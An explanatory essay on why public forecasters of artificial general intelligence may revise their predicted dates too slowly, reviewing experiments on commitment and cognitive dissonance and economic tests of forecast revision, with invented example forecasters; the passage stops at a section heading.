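# Reputation and the Cost of Changing a Public AGI Forecast

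## What is reputational lock-in?

Reputational lock-in occurs when forecasters revise a forecast more slowly, or by less, than the evidence warrants because revising it would hurt their reputation. It can affect anyone who predicts in public, but it is especially relevant to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) because many people who make them have also bet on the date, written a book around it, named a project after it or argued for it over many years. AGI is roughly AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A person's "timeline" is their forecast of when AGI, or some milestone near it, will arrive. People with short timelines expect it within a few years, while people with long timelines expect it a decade or more from now, or doubt that it will come.

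Forecasters do not share one definition of AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses adapted human cognitive tests to score AI systems against a well-educated adult, with 100% meaning AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and its GPT-5 57%. The review also lists rival standards. Some forecasters ask whether AI can do most economically valuable work, others whether it can pursue complex goals without being told how, and others whether it can automate nearly all of AI research. A system could meet one of these standards years before another. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition,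 a test or a threshold.

### What a date leaves out

A single forecast date summarizes, or should summarize, a spread of probabilities. For example, an invented forecaster named Ruth writes down the following in late 2026.

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 13% | 21% |
| 2029 | 10% | 31% |
| 2030 | 8% | 39% |
| 2031 | 6% | 45% |
| 2032 | 5% | 50% |
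| 2033–2040 | 22% | 72% |
| 2041–2060 | 13% | 85% |
| After 2060 | 8% | 93% |
| Never | 7% | 100% |

Her mode, the most likely year, is 2028. Her median, the date by which she gives a 50% chance of arrival, is the end of 2032. Both honestly summarize the same table, and they are four years apart because the probabilities decline slowly after 2028. She cannot give an average date because the average is undefined for anyone who puts some probability on AGI never arriving, as *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* explains.

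If Ruth tells a journalist "2028", she is naming a year even though she thinks AGI probably won't have arrived by the end of it. Real forecasts have this shape too. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. It peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median is 2030, and its 80% range runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord adds that academics may hope the public will hear a named year as a median, but that most people hear it as the moment they may start complaining.

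Confusing the mode with the median can also make forecasters appear to have changed their minds when they haven't. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for comparing an old mode with a newer median. The same comparison would show a four-year shift in Ruth's forecast, even though she never changed it.

The full table also lets us calculate how much Ruth should revise. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else relevant. She removes the first two rows and scales up the rest so that the remaining 79% becomes 100%. Her mode moves to 2029, and her median moves four years later, to about 2036, only because two years passed without AGI. If she now announces a median of 2033, she has under-revised, meaning she has changed her forecast by less than the new evidence warrants. This calculation can't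 show that reputational lock-in is the cause, because it doesn't explain why she chose 2033.

### Three things that could be stuck

The phrase could refer to Ruth's private belief. Say she publishes a book arguing that AGI is close because AI systems can handle steadily longer tasks, and the trend then flattens. She looks for a flaw in each disappointing result, finds one every time, and would still say 2032 if asked anonymously. She is not misleading anyone. She may even be protecting her standing in her own eyes. *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011) allows for this, on the grounds that people remember their past actions better than the evidence behind them and judge their own strength of mind by whether those actions are consistent.

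A forecaster's belief can also change while her public forecast lags behind. For example, Ruth tells two friends over dinner that she now expects AGI in 2036, but she still writes "the early 2030s" in that week's newsletter.

Falk and Zimmermann's model fits this second case closely. A person answers the same question twice, with a private clue before each answer, and the second clue contradicts the first. Being right is worth 1. Call *l* the probability she now gives her first answer (at most one half), *α* the share of people whom the audience takes to be strong-minded, and *β* the weight she puts on looking strong-minded herself. In the model strong-minded people know the answer from the start, so anyone who switches reveals that she is not one of them. She then repeats her first answer whenever

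*αβ* ≥ 1 − 2*l*.

If she gives her old answer a 30% chance of being right and half the population is strong-minded, she sticks to it once *β* reaches 0.8, meaning she cares about her image four-fifths as much as about being right. If the evidence cuts her confidence to 10%, the threshold doubles to 1.6. This kind of lock-in lowers her chance of being right, so strong enough evidence can overcome it.

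The case for reputational lock-in depends heavily on the assumption that able people never change their minds, which Li (2007) drops in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*. In her model, experts receive better information over time, and the able ones may improve faster. In that case, a mediocre expert is more tempted to defend an early report he no longer trusts, hoping it was right all along, and changing one's mind can be a sign of talent. This holds when the listener's decision depends heavily on accuracy; otherwise consistency is still better for an expert's reputation. Concern for reputation therefore does not always discourage people from revising a forecast. However, both Li's model and the laboratory experiment in Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls* include someone who eventually compares the report with what happened. An AGI forecaster's audience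 may wait many years to make that comparison. Until then, it is closer to the audience in Falk and Zimmermann's model, which never learns the right answer and can judge a person only by their consistency.

In the third case, Ruth keeps her forecast date but changes her definition of AGI. In 2026 she says that AGI means AI able to do nearly any office job unaided. At the end of 2028, the best systems write most of the world's software but still cannot run a small office for a month. She announces that AGI has arrived on schedule because, she says, "general" always referred to breadth of reasoning.

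A forecaster who never defined AGI can defend the forecast without redefining the term. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will score the last of nine predictions in an annual industry survey, the *State of AI Report 2026*, which reads "AGI 2027" and defines nothing. Still, some drift in meaning is honest. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley know well enough what it means to be inside the cloud to plan for it, but once they are in the mist they cannot say at which step they entered. People may likewise refine a definition near the threshold because the old one has stopped being useful. A forecaster who does so openly, and says how her original forecast fares under the original wording, is not using the new definition to rescue her forecast.

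### Standing still for other reasons

A forecaster can hold to a date for years, under heavy criticism, for reasons unrelated to reputation. One reason is a strong prior, where a prior is the probability she held before the new evidence came in. Suppose a result is twice as likely if AGI will arrive by 2030 as if it will not. Someone who began at 50% should move to 67%, and someone who began at 5% should move to just under 10%. Both have applied the same rule correctly, but the second appears to have barely responded to the evidence. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same prior cannot knowingly hold different probabilities, but *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* singles out the shared prior as the doubtful requirement in practice.

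People also read the same evidence differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that on tests modelled on human psychology, AI systems tested in 2025 were strong on knowledge but weak on basics such as storing long-term memories. Some readers see a few gaps left to fill, while others think the missing abilities are the foundation.

Evidence may also fail to change a forecast because it does not bear on the person's main reason for it. A sceptic whose case rests on how slowly firms and laws adapt has little reason to update on a record score in mathematics. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern. For eight weeks, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The topic was the chance that AI causes an existential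 catastrophe by 2100, so the result applies to AGI arrival dates only by analogy. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the questions that mattered most to each were largely different, and one of the best short-term questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The organisers quoted participants without naming them, which should have reduced the reputational risk of changing a forecast, but they did not rule out motivated reasoning.

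Self-reports are weaker evidence. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked through a dispute with an opponent, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Where beliefs had not shifted, scholars cited strong evidence for their original view. Some of them were surely right, but someone affected by lock-in would give the same answer.

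Other causes are harder to justify but also don't depend on an audience. Falk and Zimmermann mention the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts and the effort of rethinking a question. Either could keep Ruth's forecast at 2033.

### Ways of being committed

A public commitment ties a person to a position before an audience, and different kinds of commitment fix different parts of that position. A bet fixes a date and resolution criteria, the conditions that decide who wins, so neither party can quietly redefine AGI for the purposes of that bet. It does not commit them to their reasons, and either can win by luck. A book fixes a reason, because the author cannot edit the argument once it is in print, but it may be loose about the year. A project name that includes a year fixes a date, which people repeat without the probabilities whenever they mention the project. A newsletter mostly fixes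 an identity, because readers subscribe to an outlook, though its writer can easily say in any weekly issue that something has changed. Long advocacy also fixes an identity and usually a reason, and other people may have chosen jobs or research topics on the advocate's word.

These differences affect which kind of lock-in to expect. A famous year with a vague definition leaves the third route open, while a well-drafted bet closes it, so any strain falls on the belief or the public statement. Timing may also matter, because in a model by the economist Tajika, an expert who cares about reputation speaks at the first opportunity and then sticks to that opinion. If something similar holds for AGI forecasts, some of the earliest public dates come from the people least inclined to change them.

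Reputational lock-in can affect forecasters with short timelines and those with long ones. Suppose Ruth has called her newsletter *Two Years Out*, and two years pass. Some of her subscribers have turned down long training courses because of her. If she writes "probably 2036", critics will quote it as proof that the alarm was always false, and some allies will say that she has given governments an excuse to wait. Now take Anton, an invented professor who has argued for fifteen years that systems trained mainly on text cannot do original science. He has a textbook, former students who teach from it, and a bet. Then such a system produces a result that specialists in his own department accept as original. To shorten his timeline, he would have to concede the point to people he has publicly called gullible. It would be easier to say that the result was not really original. He has more room than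 Ruth to dispute that he was wrong, because her forecast fails on a known date, while a forecast of 2060 can only be challenged during his career by events whose significance he can contest.

### Telling lock-in from the rest

The best evidence for lock-in would be a difference that appears only when people have standing to lose, since an unchanged date alone doesn't show it. Falk and Zimmermann looked for such a difference in the laboratory by asking people to make repeated estimates, in one condition while an observer chose whom to hire for a further task, and in another where looking consistent brought no such advantage. Estimates were more consistent in the first condition, and neither mental discomfort nor the effort of thinking would predict that gap. For AGI, the equivalent would be a forecaster whose signed forecasts are always closer to their established public position than their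 anonymous or private ones. Other evidence would be committed forecasters revising less than uncommitted ones with similar views and the same information, or a forecaster changing the definition of AGI just before a deadline so that the predicted date still holds.

Evidence against lock-in would include forecasters who said in advance what would change their forecasts, then changed them if it happened and kept them if it did not. If people with no public stake update just as slowly, that suggests some other cause. A private forecast that matches the public one also suggests another cause, but it only rules out a public statement that lags behind the forecaster's belief. The two would still match if the belief itself were locked in. Large shifts by whole camps also count against any strong version of the idea. Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, notes that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline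 meant ten to twenty years, which is what many defenders of long timelines say today.

Some observations fit both reputational lock-in and learning from peers. If Ruth revises her forecast only after three respected colleagues revise theirs, she may have been waiting until a change was less risky to her reputation, or she may trust their judgement and have learned something from their change of mind. Rosenberg and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when both of their groups rated future shifts among their peers as highly informative. They thought learning was the more likely explanation but left the question for later work.

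## Does stating a view in public make it harder to change?

Laboratory experiments since the 1950s have mostly found that people who commit to a view change it less afterwards. It is much less clear why commitment has this effect, or whether an audience strengthens it. Both questions matter here because reputational lock-in requires an audience, real or imagined.

### Lines on a card

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students at New York University say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but on 12 of every 18 trials the other participants all gave the same wrong one. In one version, the others were three accomplices sitting in the room. In another, students sat behind partitions and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel. Each student did 18 trials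 with the lines in view and 18 from memory, and so had 24 chances to give the same wrong answer as the others.

Some students wrote nothing before they learned the others' answers. The rest wrote down their own answers first, some more privately than others. The table shows how often, on average, the students went along with the wrong answer.

| What the student did first | Behind partitions | Face to face |
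|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each trial | 3.90 | not run |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet and handed it in | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Writing an answer on paper cut errors by about three-quarters. Signing the sheet and handing it in did not reduce them further. Behind partitions, error rates with and without signing were practically the same, and face to face, the students who signed gave in a little more often. Public commitment reduced errors more than private commitment only when the private answer was written on an erasable pad.

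Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the unsigned sheet felt public, as if others could see what was on it. The way the pad was used gives this idea some support. Students using the pad erased each answer only after announcing their final one, so both groups could still see their first answer when they decided. The difference between the groups must come from something else, such as knowing that the record would last. But a sheet with 18 answers on it also shows its owner how often she has given way, and that could bother her even if nobody else saw it. With 11 to 13 students in each group, the experiment can't settle the matter.

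Deutsch and Gerard's experiment also can't show that people revise too little, because the students' first answers were usually right. Commitment helped them resist a bad reason to change their minds, and Deutsch and Gerard welcomed this as a support for independent judgement. A forecaster who keeps her forecast date while colleagues move towards a fashionable one may also be exercising independent judgement.

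Group pressure also complicates the comparison with AGI forecasters. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, students who had not written down their answers averaged 12.47 errors, more than twice the 5.92 of students in the same set-up without a prize. Each error hurt the group's chances of winning. Seven of the 15 students mentioned, without prompting, a sense of obligation to the others. In the laboratory, group pressure worked against a student's commitment to a written answer. If a forecaster's friends, employer and readers all share her timeline, their pressure reinforces her commitment to it, and observers may blame her public statement for stubbornness that comes from her group.

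Students who started with the harder memory trials made 5.71 errors on average across both series, compared with 4.12 for those who started with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that people yield more easily after they have yielded once. If so, a forecaster's first public revision might be the hardest, although a result about judging lines is weak evidence about forecasting.

### Wasting new information

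*Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018) comes closer to showing under-revision. Asking people to write down an initial estimate before they received more information made their final beliefs substantially less accurate. Falk and Zimmermann attribute this effect to an internal desire to act consistently, although their earlier model of consistency involved an audience.

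For example, suppose Ruth has written down a forecast of 2032, and a source she considers exactly as reliable as herself then forecasts 2040. If she gave both equal weight, she would move to 2036. But having written down 2032 could lead her to give the new source only a quarter of the weight, even if nobody else has read her forecast, and she would then move only to 2034.

If Ruth keeps her public forecast unchanged to manage other people's impressions, her private belief can still change. She would then answer 2036 in an anonymous survey, whereas she would answer 2034 if neglect were the cause. Her worry about readers may be well founded, because some observers do admire people who hold firm.

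The third candidate, cognitive dissonance, also predicts a change in belief. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that holding two conflicting thoughts is unpleasant, and that people relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. Ruth might persuade herself that the new source is worthless, or even become more sure of 2032. Dissonance could therefore push a belief further from the evidence, which simply ignoring new information can't do.

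More than one of these could be at work in the same person. Greenwald (1964), in *Behavior Change Mediated by Change in Belief*, studied why persuasive messages sometimes change a belief without changing the behaviour that should follow from it. He found this pattern only among people who had committed themselves before the message. The parallel is loose, because public forecasts are not quite the same as conduct.

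### Does discomfort change beliefs?

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave dissonance theory its most famous test. They reasoned that the tension depends on a ratio,

*D* / (*D* + *C*),

where *D* is the sum of the thoughts that clash with what a person has said and *C* is the sum of those that justify saying it. With made-up values, if *D* is 4 and *C* is 1, the ratio is 0.8. A generous payment is a good reason for having said something, so it might raise *C* to 12 and bring the ratio down to 0.25. The odd implication is that a small payment should change beliefs more than a large one.

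Students at Stanford spent an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer who supposedly had nothing to do with the experiment asked how enjoyable the tasks were, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who had told no lie averaged −0.45, those paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged +1.35. The separate interview makes it less likely that the students paid $1 gave higher ratings just to appear consistent with what they had told the next participant.

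Each group had only 20 students, and Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 others for being suspicious, refusing the job or revealing the deception. Seven of those 11 came from the $1 group. If they were the students most resistant to the lie, excluding them may have made the $1 group look more persuadable than it was.

Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own view, and told some that they were free to refuse. In theory, people who know they could have refused have less of an excuse for what they wrote, so they feel more dissonance. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 39 laboratories with 4,898 recruits. Most students wrote either in favour of raising their own tuition fees or about a neutral subject. The study it was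 modelled on had ten people in each group and found a very large effect.

The students who could refuse felt freer, but this made no difference to their opinions. On a nine-point scale of support for the unpopular policy, they averaged 2.60, compared with 2.66 for students whom the experimenter simply told to write and 2.14 for students who wrote about a neutral subject. So writing the arguments raised support by about half a point, whether or not students had chosen to write them. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted, as the theory predicts, but those who felt most conflicted ended up less favourable to the policy. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they changed their opinions to relieve the discomfort.

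Vaidis and colleagues still consider dissonance a possible explanation for the half-point. Another is self-persuasion, since people who spend five minutes thinking up reasons for something may find some of them convincing. This explanation seems more useful for forecasters, because someone who spends a year collecting reasons for one date may come to believe in it more strongly just from doing so.

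The replication manipulated choice, so it doesn't directly overturn the $1 and $20 result. But its team also has doubts about the wider research. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) answer commentators on the project by pointing to studies across dissonance research that were too small to detect the effects they tested for. The psychologist Eddie Harmon-Jones, defending the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism*, objects that sceptics are leaving out a huge amount of supporting evidence from other kinds of experiment, such as those on difficult decisions and effort. However, the size of the studies matters more here than their number, because a literature full of small studies can look convincing when the successful ones are easier to publish. The largest study to use researchers' favourite design for testing the theory did not find its central effect.

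These experiments also differ from forecasting in a way that would matter even if they had all replicated. The students said things they did not believe, whereas Ruth believed her 2032 forecast when she announced it. Her difficulty begins later, when evidence accumulates against her forecast. The classic source on that situation is *When Prophecy Fails*, a book about a group that predicted a flood.

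### After the date passes

In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described secretly joining a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who expected a flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, the group kept its beliefs and began eagerly looking for converts. Writers discussing a missed AGI date will be tempted to cite this account.

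Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes the original account using the researchers' own recently unsealed notes. Martin's followers had been recruiting for months before December. Afterwards Martin recanted, and the group soon dissolved. Riecken had let the members treat him as a spiritual authority, and he later wrote that he had "precipitated" a crucial scene on the night itself.

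That night Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job for promoting the prophecy, said that he had cut all his ties and could not let himself doubt. This sounds like lock-in, but he was answering Riecken, who had just pretended to be losing faith and asked for help. We can't know what Laughead would have said, or believed, if nobody had asked him for reassurance.

Kelly also cites later studies of failed prophecy. Pentecostals who expected an apocalypse did not start recruiting when it failed to arrive, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and failed dates reduced recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. Groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find and study than groups that vanish, so belief appears to survive more often than it does. Studies of AGI forecasters may have the same bias, because people who keep forecasting after a missed date are easier to find and interview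 than people who lose interest.

Harmon-Jones defends the theory by noting that it never predicted that belief would always grow stronger after a failed prediction, and that Festinger and his co-authors set five conditions for this to happen. The person must hold the belief with conviction, have taken steps that are hard to undo, have believed something specific enough for events to refute, face evidence that clearly refutes it, and have support from fellow believers. Public AGI forecasters could easily meet the first, second and fifth conditions. The third and fourth are harder to meet, because a forecaster who left AGI undefined may never face a clear failure and would then have little need to become more fervent.

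### Paid and unpaid advocates

If a good excuse weakens commitment, payment should weaken it even for people who say what they believe. Kiesler and Sakumura (1966), in *A Test of a Model for Commitment*, paid people different amounts for an act that fitted views they already held, then gave everyone a strong message arguing the opposite. Those who had been paid more moved further towards the opposing message. Their explanation is that a larger payment binds a person less to the act. Someone who was paid well to state a view can tell herself she did it for the money.

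Suppose a consultant receives a large sum for a report arguing that AGI will arrive by 2030, which she believes. Ruth makes the same argument unpaid in her spare time. Given the same contrary evidence, the consultant should change her view more than Ruth, even though people usually suspect paid advocates of being more stubborn.

I would not stretch it far beyond one-off fees, though.

 

Participants in the experiment were paid for something they had already done, and they faced no penalty for changing their minds afterwards. A salary at an organisation built around short timelines is different, as is a speaking career as a prominent sceptic, because the money may stop when the view changes. Regular pay could therefore weaken a person's attachment to the belief while giving her a strong reason to keep stating it. People also choose whether to become unpaid advocates, so Ruth may be harder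 to persuade than the consultant only because she was surer to begin with.

### Having to answer for it

Management researchers have studied a related problem called escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a chosen course after evidence that it is failing. In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), business students played an executive allocating research money between two divisions of a company. Some made the first allocation themselves, while others inherited a predecessor's choice. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it gave it more of the next round's money than students who had inherited the choice.

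*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman and colleagues, 2012) pooled decades of this research and found that escalation has many causes, including money already spent and threats to the decision-maker's self-image, so reputation explains at most part of it. Persistence is also sometimes sensible in business, because extra money can rescue a struggling division, but a second book defending 2032 does not make 2032 more likely. Staw's result about inherited choices carries over best to forecasting. If Ruth hands her forecasting model to a new colleague, the colleague should find it easier than she would to change the date.

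Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the evidence on accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to others, in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They found that it improves judgement only under fairly narrow conditions. People tend to think through objections in advance if they learn, before forming a view, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose opinions they don't know. If they already know what the audience thinks, they tend to shift towards that view. If they have already taken a position, they tend to spend their effort defending it.

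Someone who will be judged only by the outcome has a reason to defend her earlier choice, especially if it is going badly. Someone who must explain how she reached her judgement has more reason to consider both sides, because she can defend a fair process even if her answer was wrong. But Lerner and Tetlock report that accountability can also make people give more weight to irrelevant details, so a forecaster under constant questioning might start moving her date with every product launch.

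Most public AGI forecasters are accountable in the less helpful way. They publish a date first, then defend it to readers whose opinions they know well, and they may not find out for decades whether they were right. It would be better for Ruth to learn before she starts work that a panel whose views she doesn't know will question her about her method, and to face the same panel again each year.

### What this predicts for forecasters

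A forecaster will probably find it somewhat harder to change a date they have put on record than one they have only thought about. The number of people who have read it may matter less. If the result with the unsigned sheets carries over, a forecaster with forty readers could find it nearly as hard to change a date as one with forty thousand. Reputation alone would not easily explain that, since the second forecaster has far more of it to lose.

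The predictions apply to sceptics as much as to people who expect AGI soon. Anton's textbook is also a written commitment, and each time he assembled arguments against text-trained systems over the years, he should have persuaded himself a little more. But a missed date should not reliably make people more fervent. Kelly's evidence suggests that many will revise their views or drift away.

The students in this evidence were in a very different position from public forecasters. They had no careers, followers or bets that depended on the length of a line. Real forecasters have more to lose by changing their view, and they may have repeated it hundreds of times. But they can also explain a change. A student behind a partition could only press a button, whereas Ruth can publish two pages on what she learned and why it changed her mind. She may also care about being right, and get credit for it.

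Experimenters decided who would write an answer down, but AGI forecasters choose for themselves whether to write books. Those who do are probably surer of their views and may have better reasons for them, so a finding that authors revise less than non-authors would not show that the books caused it. An experiment that ends after an hour or two also can't show what happens over years. A forecast from 2015 might come to feel like somebody else's and be easy to drop, or it might become harder to change as colleagues and readers build on it.

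## Do professional forecasters revise too little to protect their reputations?

Professional economic forecasters publish estimates of inflation, growth and oil prices, revise them every few months in front of clients and rivals, and soon learn how wrong they were. Economists have studied these revisions since the 1980s. The average of many forecasts moves too slowly, but the evidence on whether individual forecasters revise too little is mixed. Concern for reputation doesn't always discourage forecasters from revising, since it can also make them exaggerate what they know.

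### What a cost of changing would look like

As an illustration, suppose a forecaster privately believes that AGI will arrive in year *b* and has to state a year *s*. She dislikes misreporting her belief, but she also dislikes departing from *s*₀, the year she gave last time. She picks the *s* that minimises

(*s* − *b*)² + *c*(*s* − *s*₀)²,

where *c* is how much she minds changing. Setting the derivative to zero gives

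*s* − *s*₀ = (*b* − *s*₀) / (1 + *c*),

so each revision closes 1/(1 + *c*) of the gap between her last statement and her belief. With *c* = 3 she closes a quarter of it. If her belief moves from 2040 to 2032 and stays there, her stated dates run 2038, 2036.5, 2035.4. After three revisions she has announced less than five of the eight years.

A reader who knew *c* could multiply her two-year move by four and work out that she now believes 2032. In practice, no reader knows how much she smooths, so the smoothing misleads them all.

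The second term could instead be a fixed penalty *K* for any change, large or small. This may be closer to how embarrassment works, because a headline about a forecaster changing her mind hurts about as much for a two-year change as for an eight-year one. If she moves at all, she incurs *K* however far she goes, so she might as well move all the way to *b*. Staying incurs a penalty equal to the squared gap. With *K* = 16, she keeps her stated date until her belief is more than four years away from it, then jumps to *b*. The table follows a belief that falls by two years a round for four rounds and then stops.

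| Round | Belief | Stated date, *c* = 3 | Stated date, *K* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2040 | 2040 | 2040 |
| 1 | 2038 | 2039.5 | 2040 |
| 2 | 2036 | 2038.6 | 2040 |
| 3 | 2034 | 2037.5 | 2034 |
| 4 | 2032 | 2036.1 | 2034 |
| 5 | 2032 | 2035.1 | 2034 |

The forecaster with the fixed cost looks stubborn for two rounds and impulsive in the third. Her forecast then stays two years away from her belief for as long as her belief remains at 2032. Both versions assume that she thinks only about the current revision. If she planned ahead, she might delay a change that she expected to reverse later.

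Real inflation forecasts look a lot like the last column. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) found that professionals change them rarely and by large amounts, and they explain the pattern with a model that combines a fixed cost of revising with strategic concerns. But the fixed cost could be the time it takes to rerun a large forecasting model rather than embarrassment. A forecaster with no reputation would still put off rerunning it until the news seemed worth the trouble.

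### Revisions that predict the next revision

Suppose an economist cuts her growth forecast in March, and in the past a March cut has usually been followed by another in June. She had reason in March to expect the second cut, so she should have made it then. Nordhaus (1987) turned this reasoning into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency*. If forecasters use everything they know, one revision should not help anyone predict the next.

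The smoothing forecaster fails this test. If news moves her belief unpredictably each round, the correlation between one of her revisions and the next is *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 0.75 when *c* is 3. Conversely, a measured correlation of 0.2 would imply a *c* of 0.25, meaning that the forecaster closes four-fifths of the gap at once.

Nordhaus ran 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy-consumption and oil-price forecasts, and 50 of them showed positive correlation. An earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984), found that major forecasters were rational in many respects but absorbed shocks slowly, as if they disliked the "inconsistency" of large, rapid changes. The *c* term describes this dislike, because its penalty grows with the square of the change. The paper also found possible signs that forecasters drift towards the consensus,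 which could slow their revisions too. An inattentive forecaster would produce the same correlation.

The fixed-cost forecaster can pass the test even though her stated date may be up to four years from the date she believes. Each time she revises, she moves all the way to her current belief, so one revision doesn't help predict the next. A test that looks only at revisions doesn't detect how far her stated date drifts from her belief while she leaves it unchanged.

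These tests need repeated forecasts of a single outcome, such as inflation in one year. The Bank of England's *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts* (2003) used fund managers' forecasts of British inflation in this form, because they allow checks on how forecasters use information that are not possible when the target moves. The arrival of AGI is also a single outcome, so the tests could in principle apply, but there are too few observations. A forecaster who has published five dates has made four revisions, which gives only three pairs of consecutive revisions. The medians published by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland make a longer series than most, but even that is short for this purpose.

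*Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) considers pooling forecasts of different events. For AGI, that might mean combining a forecaster's dates for automated coding, household robots and AGI. Pooling would produce more pairs, but they would add much less information than independent pairs would, because a single impressive AI system can move all three dates at once.

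### Slow averages and jumpy individuals

The average of many forecasts can change gradually even when each forecaster revises fully as soon as she learns the news. Suppose ten forecasters all say 2040. Strong evidence for 2032 comes out, and five of them read it this year and the other five next year. Each changes her forecast to 2032 on the day she reads it. The average moves from 2040 to 2036 to 2032, and because these are two equal steps in the same direction, it fails Nordhaus's test badly.

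In economics, the average professional forecast seems to change too little. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko showed in 2015 that when the average forecast rises, the outcome tends to be even higher, so the average should have risen further. A 2014 column published by the World Economic Forum, which drew on two decades of individual forecasts from 36 countries, also found that average forecasts adjusted slowly, although individual forecasters revised quite often.

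Pedro Bordalo and colleagues then ran a similar comparison for individual forecasters and found the opposite result. When an individual raised a forecast, the outcome tended to fall short of the new figure, which suggests that individuals overreact. But in *Intrinsic Expectations Persistence*, Fuhrer examined individual answers to two surveys of professional forecasters and one of American consumers, and concluded that people significantly underreact. Different methods and data could account for some of this disagreement. A person can also underreact to news about next year while overreacting to this month's figures.

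Surveys of researchers' AGI forecasts usually report the group's median. A median that barely moves is weak evidence that any one researcher revises too little.

### Testing a probability

Many AGI forecasters give a probability, *p*, that AGI will arrive by some fixed year. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives economists a way to check such probabilities over time without knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half and falls to zero when the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

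The proof takes a few lines. Call today's probability *p* and tomorrow's *q*. If she expected *q* to be higher than *p* on average, she would raise *p* now, so the average of *q* must equal *p*. It follows that

average of (*q* − *p*)² = average of *q*² − *p*².

The average fall in uncertainty is *p* − *p*² minus the average of *q* − *q*². The average of *q* is *p*, so the first terms cancel and leave the same expression.

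Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5, climbs to 1 in steps of 0.1, and turns out to be right. She seems to have revised too slowly, because her uncertainty fell by 0.25 but her movement was only 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, a fifth of what we would expect on average under the rule.

One such record does not prove that a forecaster revises too little, though. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a 50% chance of getting through the campaign without one. After each day without a gaffe, a sensible observer slightly raises her probability that he will win. If he wins, her record contains only small upward revisions. The large revision happens in the other half of cases, when he makes a gaffe and her probability falls to zero.

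It is much easier to show that a forecaster revises too much than that she revises too little. Starting from 50%, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, so eleven swings between 25% and 75% would be enough to make us suspicious of a single record. Detecting too little revision takes many records. Under the most cautious version of the test, 200 resolved questions that each began at 50% should produce total movement between 14.6 and 85.4, with 50 expected. With 20 questions the test has no lower limit, so even forecasts that never moved would not count as evidence of too little revision. Augenblick and Rabin prefer a more powerful version for practical use, but they advise against it unless total movement reaches at least 3, which would take sixty climbs like the one above.

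A forecaster who never looks at some piece of evidence will also pass the test, because her probabilities match those of a rational person who never received it. This gap matters even more for lock-in. If Anton refuses to read about a result that threatens his textbook but updates properly on everything else, he will pass.

The test still gave a clear result where there was plenty of data. In a forecasting tournament with more than 3,000 participants and nearly 300 geopolitical questions, probabilities moved about 20% more than they should have. Careless reporting could inflate this figure, but it could explain the whole excess only if someone who believed 50% might easily enter anything from 25% to 75%.

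### Why an AGI date should slip

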